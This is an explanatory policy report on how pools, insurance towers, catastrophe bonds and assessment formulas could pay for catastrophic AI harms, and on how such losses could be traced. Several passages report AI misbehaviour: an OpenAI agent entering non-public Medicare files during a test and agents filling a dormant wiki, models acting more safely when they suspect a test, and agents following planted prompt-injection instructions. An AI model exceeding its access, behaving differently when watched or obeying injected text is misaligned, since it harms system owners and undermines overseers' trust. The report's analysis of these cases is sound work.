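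Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that would benefit if the market for AI insurance grew, although it did not fund this research. Trout's warning that insurers will not offer enough coverage is more persuasive because it comes from someone in the business. The prediction that a mutual would improve safety is harder to judge from these figures.

### A tower of several layers

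*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which Trout led, combines several of these ideas in what insurers call a tower, where each layer covers losses that exceed the layers below. Frontier developers would form a mutual, with ordinary insurers helping but not providing most of the money. Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors. If a disaster would otherwise bankrupt the developer responsible, a version of Friedman's plan would spread the remaining liability across the industry. The government would cover any losses beyond that.

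Suppose the responsible developer can pay $3 billion, the mutual $2 billion, the bonds $500 million and the other developers up to $10 billion. In a $20 billion disaster, those sources would provide $15.5 billion and the government would pay the remaining $4.5 billion. These amounts are illustrative, because the proposal does not set the size of any layer.

In return for its promise, the government could require security measures, demand information or charge premiums. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of AI models, which private evaluators could not run themselves.

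The report cites the Price-Anderson Act as a precedent and describes the government as the Act's third layer. The government has not had that role for large reactors since the federal indemnity ended in 1982. A guaranteed public layer for AI would resemble the terrorism programme or the 1957 nuclear indemnity more than today's nuclear pool.

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers helped write the report. Their involvement may not mean that the industry supports the plan, because the report states that its listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. It also calls its treatment of catastrophes preliminary.

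*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes a similar plan with three tiers. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses, and the federal government would reinsure the largest ones. This pool would cover losses short of a catastrophe, whereas Friedman's plan applies only to losses large enough to overwhelm a developer.

### Pools for hospitals, banks and employers

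Afroze would organise pools by the industry that uses AI and model them on the shipowners' clubs. The first three would cover finance, healthcare and human resources. Companies that sell AI systems and organisations that use them would have to join once they passed a threshold, such as 10,000 employment decisions a year for an employer. Members would pay according to how widely they use AI and what precautions they take.

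Victims would apply to the pool instead of suing, and would not have to prove fault or work out whether the seller or the user was to blame. The pool might pay fixed amounts for some harms, such as discrimination by a hiring system. It could then recover the money from a member that had been negligent or broken the pool's rules.

| Part of a claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $50 million | The pool for that industry |
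| $50 million to $500 million | All the industry pools together |
| Above $500 million | Outside reinsurers |

If a diagnostic system caused $300 million of harm, the healthcare pool would pay the first $50 million. If the three pools split the remaining $250 million equally, each would pay about $83 million, so banks and employers would help pay for a medical failure they had no part in.

Sharing losses between industries works best when those losses are independent. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of AI deployments. A fault in one model could produce large claims in hospitals, banks and personnel departments at the same time. Afroze's pools look better suited to the many harms of everyday AI use than to a catastrophe. For losses above $500 million, they would also depend on outside reinsurers, and that is the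 level at which Trout expects insurers to stop offering cover to developers.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who pays for the loss | Trigger | Cap | Role of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability (2025) | The other frontier developers | The responsible developer cannot pay in full, or an earlier threshold | None specified | Imposes the charge |
| Capped strict liability (2024) | Insurers or a mutual | A "critical AI occurrence" | Yes, amount not set | Makes insurance compulsory |
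| AI Disaster Insurance Program (2024) | The government, which charges fees in advance | A disaster too large to insure | None specified | Insures developers |
| Narrow insurance mandate (2025) | A mutual, or insurers jointly | Liability for a named catastrophic risk | Required cover of about $2 billion or more each | Requires cover and can force insurers to provide it |
| Layered tower (2026) | A mutual, investors, other developers and the state | Different for each layer | Not set | Covers the excess |
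| Industry pools (2026) | Sellers and users of AI | An accepted claim, without proof of fault | $500 million before reinsurance | Makes membership compulsory |

Of the stand-alone plans, only Friedman's would bill developers after a rival's disaster, as the nuclear pool would. The others would collect premiums or fees beforehand, although a mutual could ask its members for more money after a bad loss.

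Most of these ideas come from a small group of people. Trout wrote three of the proposals and led a fourth, which adopts Friedman's idea for one of its layers. The overlap makes the plans easier to combine, but it also makes their agreement on mutuals and shared liability weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also raise money from investors outside the AI and insurance industries. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the separate company releases some or all of the money to pay for it. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends. Because the money is set aside from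 the start, victims don't have to rely on other developers' promises to pay.

The proposal estimates the yearly cost as

expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss),

with each amount expressed as a percentage of the money invested. The risk multiple is the extra return that investors demand. With an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, developers would pay 10% to 14%. If five of them spent $10 million each, the total of $50 million would support between about $350 million and $500 million of cover. They would be paying five to seven times the expected loss.

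The bonds need a precise trigger for payment. A court award would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment but might not match the harm. The bond could instead pay out once AI-related losses across the industry passed some total. Nobody would then have to prove which company was responsible, but a careless developer would benefit along with the rest. The proposal would make developers with worse safety ratings pay investors a higher return.

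Technology shares would probably fall after an AI disaster, so investors could lose money on their catastrophe bonds and their shares at the same time. This is less likely with a hurricane. If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed, according to AI Frontiers. It might also mean only that investors could not judge the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that developers know far more about their systems than investors do, so somebody would still have to do the costly work of assessing the risk. It also puts catastrophe bonds at only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market.

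According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. That would be a useful layer in an insurance tower but would not cover a very large disaster by itself.

### Insurance for each developer alone

The law could instead require each developer to carry its own insurance, with no claim on its rivals. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) offers this as an alternative to private auditors that developers would choose and pay. Those auditors would have a reason to be lenient because they would depend on developers for business. An insurer that underestimates a risk may have to pay the claims.

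Insurers would set premiums based on the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how the developer releases its models. They would reassess the policy after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download a model. A developer that was hard to assess would pay more, which would give it a reason to share information.

Weil and Trout disagree most about the supply of insurance. Weil thinks a legal requirement would lead insurers to offer cover, because they have priced new risks before, including satellites and nuclear reactors. Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would offer much more than $500 million. The nuclear example only partly supports Weil's view, because insurers had to form a pool to offer even $60 million of cover in 1957.

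Weil accepts that individual insurance will not pay for the largest catastrophes. An insurer can go bankrupt too, so beyond a certain point it has no more at stake than an auditor. Weil would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. For losses too large to insure, Weil suggests Friedman's shared liability and a public backstop. Individual insurance is thus an alternative to a mutual for smaller losses, and a pool could still cover larger ones.

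### What Congress is considering

The main House bill on catastrophic AI risk is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require frontier developers to write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The commerce secretary could also suspend development that posed an imminent catastrophic risk (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The bill does not require insurance, but Weil writes that an amendment could connect its system of independent reviewers to insurers.

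Two proposals from October 2026 also focus on preventing disasters. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework calls for federal safety standards, continuous testing and reports of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government ask a judge to block a model that posed an immediate danger of a disaster. The bill defines a disaster as over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. Neither MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* nor Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists insurance or a loss pool among the main provisions of the proposal it covers.

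Other proposals would make developers easier to sue. Trahan also released a draft called the CLAIM Act in October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would help third parties sue developers whose agents cause harm. At a Senate hearing the week before, Josh Hawley, a Republican, argued that AI companies should face the same product liability rules as other manufacturers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

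A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 comes closer to shared liability. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), a developer and a business using its system could be jointly liable if both contributed to the harm. A victim could then normally collect the full amount from either one. In a loss pool, by contrast, companies with no part in the accident would also have to pay.

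None of these federal measures is known to include a loss pool. Some industry officials have asked for a government backstop, Hindustan Times reports, but a backstop alone would put the cost on taxpayers rather than on other developers. The same report describes an idea from David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force, under which an insurer might in some cases refuse to cover executives' personal liability if their company reported a safety problem under the industry's voluntary agreement on controls. That would pressure executives through existing insurance but add no money for victims.

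The liability bills still matter to a future pool, because Friedman's plan has little effect unless courts hold developers liable. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats are preparing legislation on AI testing and company liability after winning both chambers in the November elections. They take control of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump could veto a bill. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules.

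## Who could be charged for an AI catastrophe, and by what measure?

Most AI proposals would charge frontier developers, but existing pools in other industries show who else could be charged. The nuclear pool charges companies that run the dangerous equipment, and for AI those might be the businesses that deploy agents. The oil funds charge importers, and a similar AI fund could charge cloud companies that host foreign models. California's wildfire fund also charges customers.

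A useful payer can help prevent the harm, has money that a court or agency can collect, and can't easily avoid the charge.

| Candidate | Can it prevent the harm? | Can a pool find it and collect? | How could it escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | More than anyone else | Usually, though some would owe more than they have | Close, move abroad or stay below a threshold |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Only by refusing service | Yes, they are few and rich | With difficulty |
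| Firms that deploy agents | Partly, by limiting what agents may do | Only with a lot of paperwork | Switch to a model outside the pool |
| End customers | Hardly at all | Through the prices they pay | Switch to a model outside the pool |

### Developers, and the laws that already define them

Developers choose how to train a model, test it before release and can usually withdraw it afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would therefore make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. Frontier developers that helped build the same model would be jointly liable. The bill would impose no liability on resellers, cloud companies, end users or businesses that use the model, and it would void contracts that make them cover a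 developer's liability.

A pool of frontier developers would have few members. Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. State laws already define such companies. Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including its affiliates' revenue. New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold, and the EU's is a tenth as high, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. These laws require reports and safety plans rather than payments, but a legislature could use their definitions to decide which firms to charge.

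A fixed threshold will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, and Epoch AI expects tens to hundreds by 2030. The number of payers would grow more slowly, since one company may train several models. Many of the new payers would be well behind the frontier. In October 2026 David Sacks objected that the 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's draft bill would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. A pool would need similar reviews, and it should settle each year's membership in advance so that nobody can lobby to change it after a disaster.

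### Suppliers, deployers and customers

Cloud companies and chip makers would be easy to collect from, and some, such as Google, are frontier developers too. But a cloud company knows more about how much computing a customer uses than about what the resulting model can do, and a chip maker knows even less. If they had to pay for AI disasters, they would want to turn away risky customers but would have no good way to identify them. They would also pass some of the cost on to customers who use the same chips for weather forecasts or drug research.

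Suppliers may be more useful as a source of records. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, notes that companies running computing facilities may be able to verify how much compute a developer used. The oil funds similarly check receivers' reports against trade data already.

A business that deploys an agent decides which accounts it can use, how much it can spend and when a person must approve its actions. These controls could prevent some accidents, but the business usually can't retrain the model or test whether it could help design a weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion to the first bill, would allow joint liability across the whole AI supply chain. Joint liability is reasonable for a deployer that contributed to an accident. But if a bank loses control of a trading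 agent, it is harder to justify charging a hospital that uses AI to schedule appointments.

Customers would probably pay much of the bill anyway. Suppose developers with combined AI revenue of $100 billion a year had to raise $10 billion. A 10% surcharge would cover it in one year, or they could borrow at 5% interest and charge about 1.3% for ten years. Florida's policyholders have paid surcharges of about that size, but they had few ways to avoid paying. AI customers could avoid the surcharge by downloading a free model and running it themselves.

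### Open models, foreign developers and firms that have closed

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can copy, change and run it. The developer can't withdraw the model later or see everyone who uses it, so a charge can only encourage care before release. The Future of Life Institute would make the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes during the five years after release, even if someone else had modified the model.

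A pool could keep charging the developer for the same five years. But a company that gives a model away can't recover the charge from sales of the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* links open models to benefits for competition, privacy and science. A large charge would probably discourage many open releases. The pool would also need a rule for who pays if a disaster happened in the sixth year.

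A state may be unable to collect from a foreign developer that its law covers. The California, New York and Illinois laws apply to any frontier developer whose models people in those states can use. A company with American customers and offices has business and property at risk if it ignores an assessment, but one that only publishes free model weights may have no assets in the country to seize. Its liability for harm may also be unclear. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a South-East Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American company's is unsettled.

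The Chinese developer DeepSeek combines several of these problems. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that its latest models at the time fell below California's compute threshold. Yet US government tests found them far more vulnerable than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic to hijacking and to jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards). If a model like this caused a disaster, the pool would have to leave victims unpaid or charge American developers for damage caused by a company that had never joined.

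The oil funds deal with a similar problem by charging the company that receives the oil, wherever the ship comes from. An AI pool could charge American companies that host a non-member's model for their customers. Those companies are within reach of US courts, can count the requests they handle and can choose a different model. The charge would still not apply to people who run the model on their own computers.

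Start-ups can avoid the charge without going abroad. A company with $499 million in revenue is not a large developer under SB 53, whatever it has trained. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while debating the bill, although they acknowledged in the final law that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future. The pool could remove the sudden jump at the threshold by counting only revenue above $500 million, as the FDIC did with uninsured deposits above $5 billion. A company with $600 million in revenue would then pay on $100 million. But a start-up with a dangerous model and no revenue would still pay nothing, which is a reason to base membership on what a company has trained, even if the pool uses revenue to set how much each member pays.

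Other companies may train a dangerous model and then close. Reactor owners can normally leave the nuclear pool after closing a plant and removing its fuel, but copies of an AI model remain just as dangerous after its developer closes. SB 53 covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, while the first Future of Life Institute bill covers a company that "develops, maintains, or controls" one. A company that had given up its models might argue that the Institute's bill no longer covered it.

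Neither definition helps if the company has no money left. A pool could require any buyer of the weights to take over the obligation, or it could collect a deposit before the model is released. If the pool expected a model to cause an average of $10 million a year in unpaid losses, a $50 million deposit would cover five years of expected losses. But that deposit would cover very little of an actual catastrophe, and the remaining members would have to pay the rest.

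### Dividing $10 billion among four firms

Suppose a developer causes a catastrophe and goes bankrupt, leaving $10 billion of damage unpaid. The pool can divide the bill among the four remaining firms by revenue, by training compute or by an equal mix of the two.

| Firm | Revenue share | Bill by revenue | Compute share | Bill by compute | Bill by equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $5 billion | 40% | $4 billion | $4.5 billion |
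| B | 30% | $3 billion | 20% | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| C | 15% | $1.5 billion | 10% | $1 billion | $1.25 billion |
| D | 5% | $0.5 billion | 30% | $3 billion | $1.75 billion |

Firm D trains very large models but sells little. Its bill rises from $0.5 billion to $3 billion if the pool charges by compute instead of revenue, and every other firm's bill falls. If the four firms together earn $100 billion a year, D would owe 60% of its annual revenue under the compute measure, and A would owe 8%.

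D might not be able to pay that much. If it could pay only $1 billion and the others covered the missing $2 billion in proportion to their compute, A's bill would rise to about $5.1 billion, slightly more than under the revenue formula.

Friedman suggests estimating each firm's riskiness from a mix of compute, parameter count (the number of weights in a model) and revenue from AI products. A version of the proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) names only compute and revenue as examples. With those two measures, a firm's share could be

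*w* × its share of compute + (1 − *w*) × its share of revenue,

where *w* is the weight on compute. Friedman's essay does not set the weights. Each increase of 0.1 in *w* adds $250 million to D's bill, so the other three firms would want a higher *w* whatever they thought about the danger. Friedman compares the formula with the FDIC's, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to match the bank failures behind the FDIC's measures.

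### Does compute track danger?

Developers can estimate training compute in advance, and there are established methods for measuring it. Researchers disagree about how well compute predicts risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes three camps: those who support compute thresholds, those who reject them, and those who would use them only alongside other measures.

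Even the amount of compute depends on what the pool counts. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5. But developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI was spending much more on experiments. A charge based on final runs could therefore have fallen while one based on all development rose. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found no standard method for deciding what to count. SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications, but people could still dispute whether failed experiments or the compute used to generate training data should count.

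None of the threshold rules that *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews counts inference, the computing a model does when people use it. A capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in one system might need only 10²⁴ in another that reasons for longer or tries many answers. Under a formula based on training compute, the second developer would owe 1% as much for an equally capable system. Fine-tuning (further training on selected data) can also change a model's risks, and typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

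Lowering the threshold would catch many harmless projects. *Small models, big threats* (2026) calculates that the compute used for one academic biomedical experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. This is good evidence that small models can be misused, but fake images and text are far less severe than the catastrophes a pool would cover.

A developer might also hide its training by spreading it over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) found in simulations that training this way could exceed proposed compute limits. Over ordinary internet connections, reaching 10²⁵ operations would cost about three times as much as training in one place. Few commercial developers would pay that much to avoid a charge they might never owe. Selling the model would also reveal the developer.

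Parameter count looks like a worse measure than compute. Friedman warns that a fixed parameter threshold could soon miss dangerous models, because new designs can do as much with fewer parameters. Similarly, if the formula used parameter count, a developer could cut its bill by making a smaller model that was just as dangerous. Some models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each answer, so the pool would have to decide which ones to count.

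### Revenue and usage

Revenue is a better guide to what a firm can afford, and accountants already check it, but AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest. If a software company adds a model to its office programs and raises the price by 10%, it could argue that only the increase comes from AI. Like the proposed charge on nuclear suppliers' sales, a charge on revenue would also make a developer pay more if it sold a safer product at a higher price.

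Usage shows how many people and businesses are exposed to a model's faults. The EU's AI Act already lets regulators consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. But developers disclose little about usage, and those that release open models may not know how much their models are used. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests collecting figures from the companies that host models, which can count downloads or requests.

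Usage would be most helpful as a measure of risk from faults that affect many customers. It is a poor measure of the risk that a model causes a disaster inside the laboratory, before it has any customers. A charge based on usage would also be higher for a million requests for recipes than for one request for help making a pathogen, even though the pathogen request is more dangerous.

### Safety tests and audits

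Charging firms according to their models' safety test results would reward them for safer models, if the tests measured safety well. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models through 56 standard tests, 39 of them about safety. Tests meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found similar disagreement among tests for agents. To see how this could affect a bill, suppose the developers of two small models from 2024–25 split it according to how far each model falls short of a perfect score of 1.

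| Test | Llama-3.1-8B score | GPT-4.1-nano score | Llama developer's share | GPT developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm: avoiding harmful tasks | 0.89 | 0.42 | 16% | 84% |
| InjecAgent: ignoring planted instructions | 0.32 | 0.94 | 92% | 8% |

Wang and colleagues point out that the tests measure different behaviour, so both can be valid even though they disagree. But the choice of test could decide who pays. The AgentHarm score also depends on how much of a harmful task the model completes, so a model could score well because it can't do the task rather than because it refuses.

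Developers could also exploit weak scoring rules. In a third test, R-Judge, models read records of agents' actions and judge whether the actions were safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models on the main score.

Even a score obtained honestly may be on the wrong scale for setting a charge. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve people's exposure to harm. An assessment proportional to the score would still halve the developer's bill.

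Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In simulated robot tasks, *SayDo* (2026) found that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of cases where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. More realistic tests may reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 in simulations of ordinary use and found signs of test awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, much closer than the rates in traditional tests.

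Audits will soon provide another measure. From 2028 Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year and publish a summary of the findings, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditors will check compliance with the law and internal controls, so a developer could pass while building a more dangerous model than its rivals. A pool could add a surcharge for serious failings, but a pass would be weak grounds for a large discount.

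A better measure would estimate the harm itself. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing limits for misuse on expected harm, taking into account how a developer releases its model. It offers a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, but data on biological risks are scarcer. Expert estimates of how much AI would help at each stage of an attack are a key missing input.

### A fee set by surveying experts

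Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program would base its fee on a survey that includes developers, who know a lot about their own models but would gain from understating the danger. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

1. A government agency writes the questions. One might ask how likely a model trained with a given amount of compute is to cause a certain disaster within a certain time.
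2. Each year, developers and independent experts choose an answer and predict how everyone else will answer.
3. The agency pays people more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted, or if their predictions were accurate.
4. The agency uses the answers to set fees for training runs until the next survey. Only developers that took part may train a new frontier model during that period.

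The fee would depend on effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the training method. This would keep a developer from lowering its fee just by training an equally capable model with fewer operations.

The main part of a respondent's score is

log(share of people who gave that answer ÷ share the group predicted).

Suppose 40% of respondents put the risk above 1 in 10,000, but the group had predicted that only 25% would. Each person in that 40% scores the natural logarithm of 0.40 ÷ 0.25, or about 0.47. The group had predicted that the other 60% would be 75%, so each of them scores the natural logarithm of 0.60 ÷ 0.75, or about −0.22.

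This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will usually expect that view to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, so reporting it looks like the best way to score well. The argument depends on most other people answering honestly and on nobody having a stronger reason to lie. Respondents must also predict from their own knowledge, so Trout would bar them from polling the experts just before the official survey.

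Developers have a reason to lie. Suppose the agency sets the fee for the earlier $1 trillion disaster by averaging 100 estimates of its probability. If every estimate is an honest 1 in 10,000, the fee is $100 million. A developer that answers "zero" instead lowers its own fee by $1 million, so the payment for honesty has to be worth more than that.

Trout's alternative is to calculate each developer's fee without using that developer's own answer. The developer then gains nothing by understating the risk, but it can raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating. If it answers "1 in 100", a rival's fee doubles to $200 million. Using the median answer instead of the average would largely prevent this.

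Collusion is harder to prevent. If five developers among the 100 respondents all agree to answer "zero", each one's fee falls by about $4 million, even though the agency ignores a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee. With only 20 respondents, each would save about $21 million. Trout would therefore make the vast majority of respondents independent experts, fine developers heavily for colluding and reward whistleblowers. Enough independent experts could be hard to find, since many people who understand frontier models work for the developers or may hope to.

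The survey would also have to cover more than compute. Otherwise a careful developer and a careless one would owe the same fee for equally large runs.

Honest experts can still be wrong, and they disagree widely. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth put it at 25% or more. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. A post-funded pool could still use such a survey to choose the weights in Friedman's formula before a disaster, when no firm knows whether it will be at fault or among those paying.

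## How could an AI loss be traced, and its claims verified?

Harm from AI may be harder to trace than a reactor leak, which comes from a known place, or an oil slick, which chemists can often match to a ship, because many more parties may be involved. One company trains a model, another fine-tunes it, and a third uses it to build an agent. A bank or hospital then deploys the agent, and a criminal may trick it. To charge anyone for the resulting harm, a pool would have to reconstruct these steps from the records of different companies, some of which would owe less if those records disappeared.

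### An agent that damages infrastructure

Suppose a city's water company uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance, and the agent shuts down most of the pumps. The water company has records from the pumps and may have a log of the agent's commands. The firm that built the agent has its instructions and settings. If the underlying model ran on its developer's servers, the developer may have the model's inputs and outputs. Together, these records could show fairly quickly what the agent did.

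It is harder to establish whose mistake it was. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests rerunning the same prompts on the developer's model without the software that other firms added. If the model makes the same mistake, the developer is more likely to be at fault. If it doesn't, investigators can check the fine-tuning data, the documents the agent consulted and the instructions it received. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single rerun would prove little.

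The cause may also lie outside these companies. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads (prompt injection) and delete them afterwards. Unless the agent's log includes a copy of the page, investigators may see only that the agent's behavior suddenly changed.

### A model that helps someone make a weapon

Suppose someone releases a pathogen after asking an AI model for help. Police may find the conversations on the attacker's computer, and the developer may have copies. But if the attacker ran an open-weight model at home, the developer has no copy, and the attacker may have wiped the only record. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this can reward developers for releasing model weights openly, which is riskier, because victims have more trouble proving which model an attacker used.

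Even a full transcript wouldn't prove that the attacker needed the model, since a textbook or another company's model might have been enough. California's SB 53, in the text that Counsel Stack publishes, defines a catastrophic risk as one to which a frontier model would "materially contribute". The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Act* (2026), excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form. A developer could therefore argue that every step was already in a library, even if the model mainly helped by finding the attacker's mistakes.

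The formula for illnesses that a product may have caused applies here. If 2% of such attackers would succeed without the model and 3% with it, the chance that a successful attack needed the model is one third, so the victims would lose. They would win only if the model more than doubled the success rate. Nobody has figures like these for real attacks, so each side would hire experts to estimate them.

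### One fault that causes many small losses

Suppose an update to a popular model makes bookkeeping agents miscalculate tax, and 200,000 businesses lose $6,000 each. The losses total $1.2 billion, but months might pass before anyone notices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that agents often appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong answers.

Each business has only its own accounts, so only the developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model, can easily see that they all used the same version at the same time. No business would pay for a forensic study to recover a $6,000 loss, but a pool could study the fault once, by comparing error rates among customers who used the new version and those who kept the old one. It could then presume that the update caused any such error made between the update's release and withdrawal, much as the vaccine programme's table presumes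 that a vaccine caused the injuries it lists. Staff would have to check only the dates and the amount of each loss.

The businesses might still have no legal claim for the pool to pay. Ramakrishnan explains that negligence law requires people to avoid causing purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan would have courts extend that duty to cases where a model behaves like a thief or fraudster, or clearly falls short of the safety people expect. An honest bookkeeping error might not qualify. The strict liability bill from the Future of Life Institute covers over $1 billion of property damage but does not mention lost income. Customers could sue under their contracts, though AI companies often use those contracts to limit what they owe.

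### How long discovery took in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files behind Australia's Medicare statistics website during an internal test. The breach should have been easy to trace, because OpenAI had built the model and was running the agent itself. The date comes from Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) and Jose and Thomas's *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (2026).

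| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the system | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing its models' behaviour | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at the agency | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency tells Australia's cyber security authorities | 89 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 98 |

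OpenAI spent the 30 days between discovering the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agency's own systems had failed to detect the breach. It checked the mailbox once a day and often received hoaxes there. When the prime minister announced the breach, the public still didn't know how the agent had got in or what files it had written to a government server.

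OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the site held only aggregate statistics. If an agent shut down a water system, people would notice the shutdown immediately, but the water company might still take weeks to learn that an AI agent was responsible, especially if the agent belonged to someone else.

An intrusion into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, went unnoticed for about a week in July, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*. Outside researchers drew attention to another case, in which OpenAI's agents had filled a dormant wiki with posts. These examples probably make discovery look quicker than it is, because they exclude incidents that remain hidden.

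### Duties to report

SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for other serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. All these deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. A five-day limit would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by 16 August, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach.

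Some incidents also fall outside the definitions. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach would not have qualified on that ground. The House bill would count any loss of control. The Next Web notes that the wiki posts fit none of the EU code's categories neatly, and that reports under the code go to officials rather than the public. A victim might therefore never learn that a report existed.

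Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such cases. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework and six incident reports. Incidents that affect third parties go on a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons, and the Medicare breach was not among the six. These third-party incidents are the most likely to lead to claims, so a pool would need confidential notice of them before they became public.

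*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and covers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Voluntary reports can reveal problems that no law yet defines. But according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, developers are unlikely to volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputations, so some disclosure will probably have to be compulsory.

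### Logs and forensic reports

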